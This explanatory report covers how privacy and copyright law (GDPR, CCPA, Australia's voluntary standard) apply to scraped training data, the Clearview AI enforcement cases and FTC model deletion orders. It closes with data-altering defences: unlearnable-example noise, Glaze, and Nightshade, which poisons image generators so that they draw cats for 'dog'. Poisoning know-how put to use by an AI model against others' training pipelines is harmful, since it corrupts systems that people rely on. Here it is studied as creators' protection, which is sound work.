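# Legal protection of training data: the GDPR, the CCPA and Australia's AI safety standard

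## How personal data and creative works end up in AI models

Developers build generative AI models, which produce text, images or sound, by fitting them to a very large number of existing examples, called training data. They take much of this data from the open web, including photographs, articles and conversations by and about people who never agreed to supply it. Privacy law, which governs the use of information about people, and copyright law, which governs the copying of creative works, are both relevant to this practice. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and California passed its Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in 2018, before generative models became common products, so regulators and courts have had to work out how these laws apply to them. Australia also has a binding Privacy Act, and its government added a Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024.

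### One photograph, two people

Suppose a photographer takes a portrait of a friend and posts it on her own website, with a caption that gives the friend's full name. A company developing an image model copies the page along with millions of others. The photographer is the author of the portrait and holds the copyright unless she has transferred it. The friend is the person described, or the "data subject" in the language of the GDPR. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a very large public collection of captioned web images, distinguishes between the person in the picture, the copyright holder, the uploader and the host of the website, who may all be different parties. Here the photographer is the copyright holder, uploader and host, while the friend is only the person in the picture and has no say over the website.

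The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". A face can meet that definition even without a name, and the portrait includes both. In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, lists names and pictures among the data that directly identify someone. The GDPR still applies to the portrait even though it was published openly. California's statute uses the term "personal information" and excludes much of what people post openly, so the friend may have less protection there.

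Copyright gives the author of an original work control over certain acts, above all copying. In a photo of a friend, for example, it covers the photographer's choices of light, framing and moment, but not facts such as the friend's name or what they look like.

Neither protection replaces the other. If the photographer sells the developer a licence, she no longer has an objection, but the developer still needs a legal basis under the GDPR for handling the friend's data (consent is one of six). The friend's consent does not license the photograph. Commercial image suppliers already treat the two separately. Getty Images told the U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, that the datasets it licenses for commercial image models include content released for privacy and publicity rights as well as intellectual property, according to the Office's 2025 study *Copyright and Artificial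 Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training*.

### From web page to output

The portrait's route into a model and out again has five steps: collection, storage and filtering, training, the finished weights, and outputs.

Training data is mostly collected by web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. A program called a crawler fetches a page, stores it, and adds the links on it to the list of pages to visit. The EDPB warns that without criteria to restrain the crawler, a short starting list can grow to cover a large part of the internet, and the company running it may know little about whose data it has gathered. Many developers start instead from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of more than 250 billion pages. The curators of DataComp CommonPool, the collection that Hong and colleagues audited, used Common Crawl's snapshots from 2014 to 2022. They extracted the address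 of each image and its "alt text", the description that a website attaches to a picture for accessibility. The alt text became the caption, so a person's name in the description stays paired with their picture. The curators then downloaded 16.8 billion images, which filtering and the removal of duplicates cut to 12.8 billion pairs of image and text.

The legal question for the photographer at this stage is whether the developer was allowed to make the copy. The U.S. Copyright Office considers it clear that building a dataset of copyrighted works involves the right of reproduction, and most commenters agreed or did not dispute this. The dispute is about defences, chiefly fair use in the United States, which permits some unlicensed uses. For the friend, the question is whether the developer had a legal basis for collecting the data. According to the EDPB, private companies often rely on "legitimate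 interest", which does not require consent, but the company must show that the processing is necessary and weigh its interest against the person's. A developer that hires a contractor to scrape data generally remains responsible if the contractor follows its documented instructions. A developer that reuses another organisation's dataset is in principle responsible for its own use of it.

While storing and filtering data, developers move files between storage systems, convert formats and build subsets, and each step makes another copy to account for under copyright law. They also discard duplicates, mislabelled pictures and explicit material. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that cleaning sometimes removes the name of a work's author, so a portrait could reach the training set with the friend's name attached but not the photographer's.

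On the privacy side, the developer must have a legal basis for keeping the data and must not keep more than it needs. Filters help only in part. CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, but anyone can switch the blurring off. Hong and colleagues also estimate that the face detector missed at least 100 million real faces, extrapolating from a random sample of 12.8 million image-text pairs, a thousandth of the whole. The sample itself included passports, credit cards and birth certificates. In 142 cases, they found a full name next to a term for the person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Of those pictures, 139 showed faces, and 20 of the 139 lacked the annotation that triggers the blur.

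Taking a picture down from a website does not remove every copy. The CommonPool dataset circulates as a table of links and captions, and each user downloads the images from those links. If a photographer deletes a portrait, later users get a dead link (about 21 per cent of the links in a sample failed in April 2025), but copies already downloaded remain. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, a similar and older dataset, and wanted them removed, one of its creators answered that the hosting website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

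Current generative models are neural networks, mathematical functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them using the stored examples. The developer's software feeds in an example, measures how far the network's output is from the expected one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole dataset. For a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, the software adds random noise to an image and has the network predict that noise with the caption as a guide. After enough examples, the network can turn pure noise and a caption into a new picture. A language model learns in much the same way, by predicting each next word, or piece of a word, from those before it.

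This too involves copying, though some of the copies last only while a batch of examples passes through memory. Under US law, copies don't count if they exist for no more than a "transitory duration", so whether these count depends on the hardware and software. The privacy question is again whether there is a legal basis. The friend may have been happy to appear on the photographer's website, but as Hong and colleagues read the GDPR, reusing such material to train AI would typically require a new legal basis.

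After training a model on a portrait, a developer can delete the image and keep the model's weights. Whether the weights still contain the portrait depends on memorisation, which means retaining a piece of training material closely enough to reproduce it. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) describes memorisation as the storage of specific training examples, usually in part, within the model's parameters, and adds that a model can memorise something without ever reproducing it in its output.

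Google told the Copyright Office that no copy of the training data is present in a model, and OpenAI described weights as large strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. File sizes give these claims some support. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the image model Stable Diffusion fits into 4 gigabytes, while the images used to train it take up around 80,000. With some two billion pictures, that leaves an average of two bytes for each. The model therefore can't store every picture, but it could still hold a small number nearly whole. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that the patterns a model learns can range from highly abstract to highly specific, and that the most specific patterns are the memorised works themselves, and so are reproductions under copyright law.

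The U.S. Copyright Office and the EDPB both say that whether a model contains its training data depends on the model. The Copyright Office considers whether a given model has retained substantial protectable expression from a given work. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the EDPB, says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting the data out, by deliberate extraction or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. If the weights contain a copyrighted portrait, everyone who copies the weights also copies the portrait, and the Copyright Office thinks that even people who had no part in the training could then infringe. Users downloaded one version of Meta's openly released Llama 3 more than six million times in one month.

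A model's outputs can repeat its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion, when given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", produced a nearly identical copy of a captioned portrait from its training set. Such a copy affects both the photographer and the person photographed, but other outputs may affect only one of them. An invented picture of the person in a new setting may copy nothing protectable from the photograph and still show someone identifiable. A picture that keeps the photographer's composition but shows a stranger's face would concern the photographer and not the person originally photographed.

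Developers can put filters between the model and the user to block certain prompts or outputs, though users sometimes find ways around them. Users' prompts may also become training data. According to a summary by the law firm Philip Lee, the taskforce that European regulators set up on ChatGPT treats training on prompts as a separate stage of processing.

### Which texts bind a developer

Much of the guidance quoted above is not strictly law, and the photographer and the friend need to know which texts they can enforce. A statute is a rule enacted by a legislature that binds everyone within its scope. The GDPR (an EU regulation that applies directly in the member states), the CCPA and the US Copyright Act are all in this category. Even a statute may not let individuals enforce it themselves. A state agency and the attorney general do most of the enforcement under the CCPA, and individuals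 can sue only in limited cases involving data breaches.

A regulator's opinion explains how the regulator reads the statute, but a court may read it differently. The EDPB wrote its 2024 opinion to answer questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In it, the EDPB tells national regulators what to examine but leaves each assessment to them. They have reason to follow the opinion because the EDPB exists to keep the application of the GDPR consistent. The EDPB's 2026 scraping guidelines carry less weight for now because it adopted them as a version for public consultation.

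Court rulings are binding, but each decides a particular dispute on particular facts. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a federal district court in California called the allegation that Meta's Llama models were themselves infringing works "nonsensical". In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), the same district court let a claim about copies inside an image model go forward. Neither ruling established what the models' weights contained. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to because, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains, the complaint in *Kadrey* had not alleged that the models could produce copies of the plaintiffs' books.

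Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which contains ten recommended practices, or "guardrails". Organisations may adopt or ignore them, and the department stated in *The 10 guardrails* that the standard "does not create new legal duties". If an Australian developer disregards it, neither the photographer nor the friend can enforce the standard itself. For the protection of training data, the department's page on *The legal landscape for AI in Australia* refers to existing privacy, copyright, confidence and contract law.

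### Technical protection measures

People and developers can also use technical methods to prevent training on data, signal an objection to it, detect it or undo it. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such methods for images and video. Some limit what a model can learn, and others help prove afterwards what data a developer used.

Altering data means changing a work before publication so that a model learns less from it, for instance by adding faint distortions to the portrait. Signalling or blocking takes place on the website. The photographer can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages crawlers should avoid, or try to block crawlers with a test such as a CAPTCHA. Detecting use means looking for evidence in a finished model or its outputs that the developer trained on the portrait. Removing influence, often called machine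 unlearning, means trying to change a trained model so that the portrait no longer affects it.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between deleting information from the training dataset and suppressing outputs that resemble it, two aims that people tend to conflate when discussing removal. Deleting a portrait from the dataset doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it, and a developer that only filters outputs still has the portrait on file.

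## The GDPR and the CCPA before generative AI, 2016 to 2022

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and the CCPA since January 2020. California voters strengthened the CCPA in November 2020, and most of the changes took effect in 2023. Neither law mentions training a model, so what a developer may do with a scraped portrait depends on general rules about collecting and using personal information.

### What the GDPR requires

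Under Article 3, the GDPR covers a company with an establishment in the EU when it processes personal data in the course of that establishment's activities. It covers a company without one if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. An American developer that sells its image model to German customers would have trouble arguing that it falls outside the law. One that scrapes European websites but has no European customers has a better argument, since only the rule on monitoring could apply to it. The EDPB wrote in 2019 that collecting personal data online does not automatically count as monitoring. According to the passage quoted in the CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022), a decision by the French privacy regulator, this depends on the company's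 purpose and especially on any later profiling, meaning automated evaluation of someone's habits, preferences or movements.

If the GDPR applies, most of its duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how personal data are processed. Article 5 requires a controller to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to reuse them in ways that conflict with those purposes (purpose limitation). The controller must also limit the data to what is necessary for those purposes (minimisation). The photographer's friend could ask why an image model needs her name, since a caption such as "woman beside a window" may work just as well for training the model on portraits.

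Article 6 lists the six legal bases. A developer scraping millions of pages has no practical way to ask everyone for consent, and it has no contract with the friend, which usually leaves legitimate interest, Article 6(1)(f). In a 2017 case called *Rīgas satiksme*, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, divided the same clause in the GDPR's predecessor into three conditions, and a controller must meet all of them:

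1. It, or someone else it is acting for, pursues a legitimate interest. A commercial aim can qualify if it is lawful and real.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest. If the controller could achieve the same aim about as well with less intrusion, it fails here.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the controller's interest.

Recital 47, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, ties the third condition's balancing to what people can reasonably expect given their relationship with the controller. For the portrait, the developer would probably meet the first condition easily. On the second, it would have to explain why it could not blur the faces or use licensed portraits whose sitters had agreed. On the third, the friend could argue that she has never heard of the developer and expected only visitors to her friend's website to see the picture. The developer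 could reply that one portrait among billions has little effect on the finished model, but this fails if the model can reproduce her face when a user types her name.

Article 9 forbids processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. Sensitive data include biometric data used to identify someone and data about health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. A photograph of a face counts as biometric data only when a company processes it by technical means that allow unique identification, as a face-search engine does. The portrait may still be sensitive for another reason, for instance if the friend wears religious dress. In August 2022 the Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. One exception allows the use of sensitive data that the person herself has "manifestly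 made public", but here the photographer posted the picture.

The friend can use her rights only if she knows that the developer has her portrait. When a controller gets personal data from somewhere other than the person, Article 14 requires it to tell that person who it is, why it wants the data, where it got them and what rights they have, normally within a month. It may skip this if informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and research and statistics are the main examples in the text. A developer with billions of captioned images and few email addresses has an obvious case for the exception. It must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public, which in practice may mean a notice on a website that the friend has no reason to visit.

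Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can object to processing based on legitimate interest by giving reasons from their own situation. The developer must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh theirs. If the objection succeeds, the person can also have the data erased under Article 17. That article requires erasure, too, when the developer no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully, so a developer that never had a legal basis cannot use the value of its dataset as a reason to refuse. The articles do not settle whether the person can demand changes to a trained model. That depends partly on whether the model's weights still contain their data.

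Article 83 of the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A person whose data has been misused can also complain to a regulator, or sue for compensation if they have suffered damage.

### What the CCPA requires

The CCPA covers fewer organisations than the GDPR. It applies to for-profit businesses that operate in California and meet at least one of three tests: annual revenue above $25 million (since adjusted for inflation), buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earning at least half of their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A "consumer" is any California resident. A large AI company easily qualifies, but a nonprofit such as Common Crawl generally does not. Nor does a small startup with little revenue that trains on scraped images without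 selling or sharing them, unless it bought the data in bulk.

A business must tell people, at or before the point of collection, what information it collects and why. It can do this when someone signs up for a service, but a crawler gathers information without any contact with the people it concerns. The statute's regulations exempt a business from giving the notice if it neither collects information directly from consumers nor sells or shares their information.

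The right to opt out has a similar gap. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), an analysis of a later bill, explains that consumers can tell a business at any time not to sell or share their personal information. "Selling" means passing it to someone else for money or other value, and "sharing" means passing it on for advertising that follows people from one website to another. The right would cover a dataset company that sells the friend's portrait to a developer, but not a developer that scrapes the portrait and trains its own model, because that developer neither sells nor shares it. A business that knows a consumer is under 16 needs permission before selling or sharing their information.

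Consumers can also ask a business to delete personal information, but only information the business collected *from* them. The developer collected the portrait from the photographer's website, so the friend could not use this right to have it deleted, even if the rest of the statute applied.

The CCPA excludes publicly available information, so it may not cover the portrait. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists three kinds of information that qualify: government records, information that a business reasonably believes the consumer or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the public, and information made available by someone to whom the consumer disclosed it without restricting the audience. The portrait fits the third kind well, because the friend sat for a photographer without limiting who could see the result, and the photographer put it on the open web. If she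 had agreed only to a private family album, the developer's position would be weaker.

One exception to the exclusion could help her. Biometric information that a business collects without the consumer's knowledge does not count as publicly available. But the CCPA's definition of biometric information concerns characteristics used, or intended for use, to establish identity, which fits a company that turns scraped faces into a search index much better than one that uses them to train a model on what portraits look like.

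The CCPA also limits changes of purpose. A business may use personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. The regulations require consent for any other use. A photo-storage company that wants to train a model on its customers' private albums would therefore have to meet this test or obtain their consent. The rule matters less for scraped material, because the CCPA excludes much of it as publicly available.

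Consumers can sue under the CCPA only when someone steals or gains access to certain kinds of unencrypted information, listed in the statute, because a business had poor security. Damages are $100 to $750 per person for each incident, before inflation adjustments, or the actual loss if that is greater. California has since changed parts of the statute with AI in mind.

### Permission in advance and the right to opt out

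Under the GDPR, a company must have a legal basis before it processes personal data, and it must be able to prove that it has one. The CCPA mostly lets a business collect and use personal information as long as it gives notice and stops certain uses when people ask. The GDPR therefore requires the developer to justify its use of the data, while in California the person whose data is used has to find out what happened and act.

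The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because in both places the developer can scrape the portrait without asking the friend and without her knowledge. But a European regulator can later decide that the balance was wrong and the whole collection was unlawful, and order the developer to delete data about millions of people, most of whom never complained. The CCPA offers no comparable remedy for a portrait that it treats as publicly available.

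### Clearview AI and the European regulators

Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017, was the first large test of how regulators would apply these rules to scraped photographs. It copies pictures of faces from social media, company websites, blogs and news articles, and computes a numerical template of each face's geometry. When a customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the software returns photographs with similar templates and links to the pages they came from. The company attracted wide attention after a *New York Times* exposé in January 2020. The CNIL put its collection at more than 20 billion images in 2022. According to noyb, an Austrian digital rights organisation, the company claimed more than 60 billion by October 2025.

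Clearview's product depends on keeping the pictures, or at least an index of them. The cases against the company concern this database, not the training of the software that computes the templates. Although Clearview is not a generative AI company, the cases matter to AI developers because many of them also gather material by copying what people have posted publicly.

The French decision sets out the reasoning most fully. Clearview had no office in the EU, so the CNIL had to show that the company's processing was related to monitoring people's behaviour. It argued that a search result amounts to a profile, because the photographs and links can reveal a person's job, habits, opinions and whereabouts. Someone who repeats the search later can also see how the profile has changed. The CNIL added that even posting a photograph is behaviour, since it reflects a choice about how much of one's life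 to expose.

The CNIL then considered whether Clearview had a legal basis for the processing. Clearview had no consent, and the bases concerning contracts, legal obligations, vital interests and public tasks did not fit a company selling a search engine for profit. On legitimate interest, the CNIL said there is "no general authorisation to re-use" personal data just because they are publicly accessible. It accepted for the sake of argument that Clearview had an economic interest, then weighed that interest against people's privacy. The processing was very intrusive, affected an enormous number of people and produced templates that could identify them. People who post photographs can expect strangers to look at them occasionally, but they do not expect the photographs to be used in facial recognition software that most of them have never heard of. The CNIL concluded that the harm to privacy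 was out of proportion to the company's commercial interest.

Part of this reasoning applies directly to the friend's portrait. She has no relationship with the developer of an image model either, and she did not expect this use. The rest applies less easily, because a developer that computes no template and offers no way to look people up intrudes less, and the CNIL gave Clearview's intrusion a lot of weight. Clearview also did not defend itself, so the committee never had to answer a company's best argument for scraping.

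The French case against Clearview shows how the individual rights worked in practice. One woman who requested access to her data got only a partial answer, after seven letters and more than four months, and Clearview demanded a copy of her identity document before giving it. Another complainant asked Clearview to erase her data and got no reply. The CNIL held that Clearview had been obliged to erase it because the company had no legal basis for processing it.

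Other European regulators came to the same conclusion. The Italian regulator had already rejected legitimate interest as a basis in February 2022, and found that Clearview did not inform people and had appointed no representative in the EU, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022). The Greek regulator's case began with an access request, which the regulator ordered Clearview to answer, according to the EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* describes a separate breach of Article 9, for processing biometric data. The French regulator returned to the case in 2023 because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance within the two months allowed, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023).

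| Country | Date of decision | Fine or penalty | What the regulator ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop scraping images of people in Italy and erase their data |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in Greece and delete what it held |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop processing data on people in France without a legal basis and delete it |
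| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million | Overdue penalty for not complying with the 2022 order |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | End the continuing violations |

The Dutch regulator also threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. The amounts in the table total €95.7 million. Austria's regulator also found the processing illegal, but noyb does not list Austria among the countries that fined the company.

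Clearview had paid none of this by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom with the Italian outlet IrpiMedia. Clearview apparently had not deleted the data either, although it told Hamburg's regulator in a separate case that it had deleted some. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it was impossible to delete French residents' data because a public photograph does not show whether someone is French. Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no customers or place of business in the EU.

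The regulators had few ways to make Clearview pay. The company appears to have no European assets to seize, and Solomon found no treaty under which American authorities would collect such a fine. When the Greek consulate in New York tried to deliver the decision, no one from the company turned up. One Greek official said the authority had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" and did not expect to collect it. The Dutch regulator has warned organisations in the Netherlands against using Clearview and has looked into holding the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some data protection violations are crimes, partly so that prosecutors could pursue Clearview's managers if they travel to Europe.

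These failures are weak evidence of what would happen to a large AI company with offices and customers in Europe, which has much more to lose than a small scraper whose assets are all in the United States. Experts told Solomon that European regulators had held firms such as Google, Amazon and Meta to account.

### Clearview in the UK and Australia

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Clearview did contest the case there. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022. The ICO also ordered it to delete UK residents' data and stop adding more, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing related to monitoring, but held that its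 work for foreign governments fell outside the law's subject matter.

The latest ruling, the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), reversed that result. On 6 October 2025, three judges held that a private company is not exempt from the GDPR just because its clients are foreign police forces or security agencies. They also read "monitoring" broadly enough to include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data with a view to later profiling, even if nobody is actively watching and a different company does the profiling. They held that a company's processing can be "related to" monitoring that only its customers carry out.

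That reading could cover a developer that stores scraped faces that its customers may later use to profile people. It is harder to apply to a developer that trains an image generator without intending any profiling. The Upper Tribunal decided only that the ICO had the power to act. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine and the deletion order should stand.

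Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025), and the Court of Appeal opened a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. The company argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that having to delete the data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). The remaining grounds are whether Clearview's processing relates to its clients' monitoring and whether serving foreign states puts it outside the law's scope, according to a written argument by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). The group says Clearview loses the whole appeal if the judges find that it monitors people itself.

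Australia's Information Commissioner had already ruled against Clearview in October 2021, after a joint investigation with the ICO. The Commissioner found that the company had breached the Australian Privacy Principles, the binding rules in the country's Privacy Act, by collecting sensitive biometric information without consent and by unfair means. It had also failed to take reasonable steps to notify people or to check the accuracy of its results. The Commissioner ordered Clearview to stop collecting Australians' images and templates and to destroy those it held within 90 days, but imposed no fine.

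Clearview appealed in Australia too, but in May 2023 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal agreed that the Privacy Act applied to the company and that it had collected sensitive information without consent. Clearview dropped the appeal that August, which left the Commissioner's order in force. A year later the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that the regulator would take no further action against Clearview for the time being. The regulator had not publicly confirmed that Clearview had deleted anything.

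### The American lawsuits against Clearview

Clearview made its most concrete concessions in the United States, under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The act requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and it lets individuals sue. In May 2022 Clearview settled a BIPA case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. It accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the act, and it agreed to let Illinois residents opt out.

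A separate class action covered people across the country. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the parties agreed that it would instead pay the value of a 23 per cent stake in the company if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. Each class member from Illinois would receive ten shares of that settlement, those from California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Clearview did not agree to any new limits on its business. On 13 July 2026, the Seventh Circuit cancelled approval of the deal in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) because nobody had represented the people who stood to get the least when the lawyers were dividing the money. The appeal judges saw no inherent problem with the equity stake or with leaving the database alone.

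The Californian claims in that case show how little the CCPA offers an individual in this situation. The opinion lists no claim under the CCPA. The plaintiffs relied instead on the state's unfair competition law, its rules against commercial use of a person's identity and its constitutional right to privacy. The Seventh Circuit agreed with the trial court that such claims were "novel and untested" compared with those under BIPA, since none of the laws behind them specifically addressed biometric data. It also called the nationwide class's unjust enrichment claim against Clearview speculative, noting that the company had taken only photographs that were already public.

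### Model deletion orders

The European orders against Clearview covered photographs and templates. In two settlements, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also required companies to destroy models they had built with people's data.

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. According to the FTC's complaint, it told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. It promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them.

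Under the settlement, announced in January 2021 and made final that May, Everalbum had to delete those photographs, the face templates it had made without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs or videos. The FTC imposed no fine. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a new face recognition model that used no data from Ever's users. If so, the order was much less disruptive than it would have been for a company with no replacement ready.

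The FTC had no general privacy statute, so it used Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It treated the company's broken promises as deception. The rationale for the remedy is that a company should not keep a product it developed by deceiving people, even after it gives up their data. The FTC had included algorithms in one earlier order, issued in 2019 against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which had deceptively harvested information from Facebook users.

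The second settlement, in March 2022, involved WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that they had collected information from children under 13 without properly notifying parents and obtaining their consent, as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires. The companies agreed to delete the information, destroy any models or algorithms developed from it and pay a $1.5 million penalty, which the Act allowed the government to seek. The Justice Department brought the case in federal court on the FTC's behalf.

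Both cases settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could make a company destroy a model over its objection. Both also concerned data from the companies' own users. The photographer's friend is in a weaker position because a developer that scraped her portrait never promised her anything. She also cannot sue under the FTC Act herself. Without a deceptive statement, the FTC would have to show that the scraping was unfair, meaning that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

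## Altering data so that models learn less from it, 2020 to 2026

The orders against Clearview did little to get people's pictures out of its database. From 2020, researchers offered people ways to alter a picture before posting it, so slightly that viewers would barely notice but enough to make it poor training data. An early tool, Fawkes, altered photographs of a face so that a recognition system trained on them would learn features closer to someone else's.

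Image generators made the problem urgent for artists, who find customers by showing their work online. For *Glaze* (2023), Shan, Cryan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists. Over 95 per cent of the artists posted their work online, and 53 per cent of those had removed some of it or expected to post less. More than half of that group thought this would significantly affect their careers. More recently, BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) describes artists who have stopped posting on Meta's platforms or are thinking of leaving, including a British watercolourist who found an account making AI versions of his paintings.

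### Unlearnable examples

An example that produces almost no error during training barely changes a network's weights. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used this in *Unlearnable Examples* to protect pictures. They added faint noise that brings the error close to zero, and the network learns to connect the noise with the correct label instead of learning what the picture shows. They worked with classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "bird" or "ship", not image generators.

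The noise comes from solving this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f'_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

- $x$ is a picture, written as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the clean training set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\delta$ is the noise, so $x+\delta$ is the protected picture.
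- $f'_{\theta}$ is a network that the person protecting the data uses to design the noise, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how far the network's answer is from $y$.
- $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the noise and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. In the experiments no pixel value could move by more than 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the full range.

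The inner minimisation finds the noise that makes the loss as small as possible for the current weights. The outer one trains the weights on the noisy pictures to reduce the same loss, so this is a "min-min" problem. The software alternates between the two until the network makes few errors. Each picture can have its own noise, or all pictures with the same label can share it.

Huang and colleagues then trained new networks on the protected pictures and tested them on clean ones. These are the results for a common network called ResNet-18:

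| Training set | Categories | Accuracy without and with individual noise | Accuracy without and with shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | 100 | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

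Random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time with ten categories and 1 per cent with a hundred. The noise also worked against three other networks that were not used to design it.

These figures depend on altering every picture in the training set. When Huang and colleagues put individual noise on 80 per cent of CIFAR-10, a network trained on the whole set reached 86.85 per cent accuracy, and one trained on only the clean 20 per cent reached 84.30 per cent. The network learned very little from the protected pictures, but the clean ones alone were enough for nearly the same accuracy.

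In one test on faces, the training set held 10,575 people, and the researchers protected all the pictures of 50 of them. The resulting model correctly named those 50 in 16 per cent of clean photographs, against 86 per cent for everyone else. But it could still judge well whether two photographs showed the same person, even for the protected people, because it had learned from everyone else's pictures how to compare faces. Clearview's search also works by comparing faces, so this kind of noise would probably have done little against it.

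### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze, released in March 2023 by a team at the University of Chicago, protects an artist's style from imitation. An imitator can fine-tune (further train) an open image generator on as few as 20 of an illustrator's works. This took less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

An image generator uses a component that converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, which capture properties such as style. Glaze chooses a different style, works out how the picture would look in that style, and searches for a small change to the original that moves its features towards those of the restyled version. People still see the original style, but a generator fine-tuned on enough of these "cloaked" pictures connects the artist's name with the wrong style.

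Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge the results. The judges considered an artist protected in 4.6 per cent of cases without cloaking and 93.3 per cent with it. A bad imitation also counted as successful protection. Protection fell to 87.2 per cent when only a quarter of the artist's pictures in the imitator's collection were cloaked.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) comes from the same laboratory but targets the company training the generator. It alters a picture of a dog, captioned as a dog, so that its features resemble a cat's. A model trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when users ask for dogs. The damage also spreads to related words such as "puppy", so a user can't avoid it by rewording the request.

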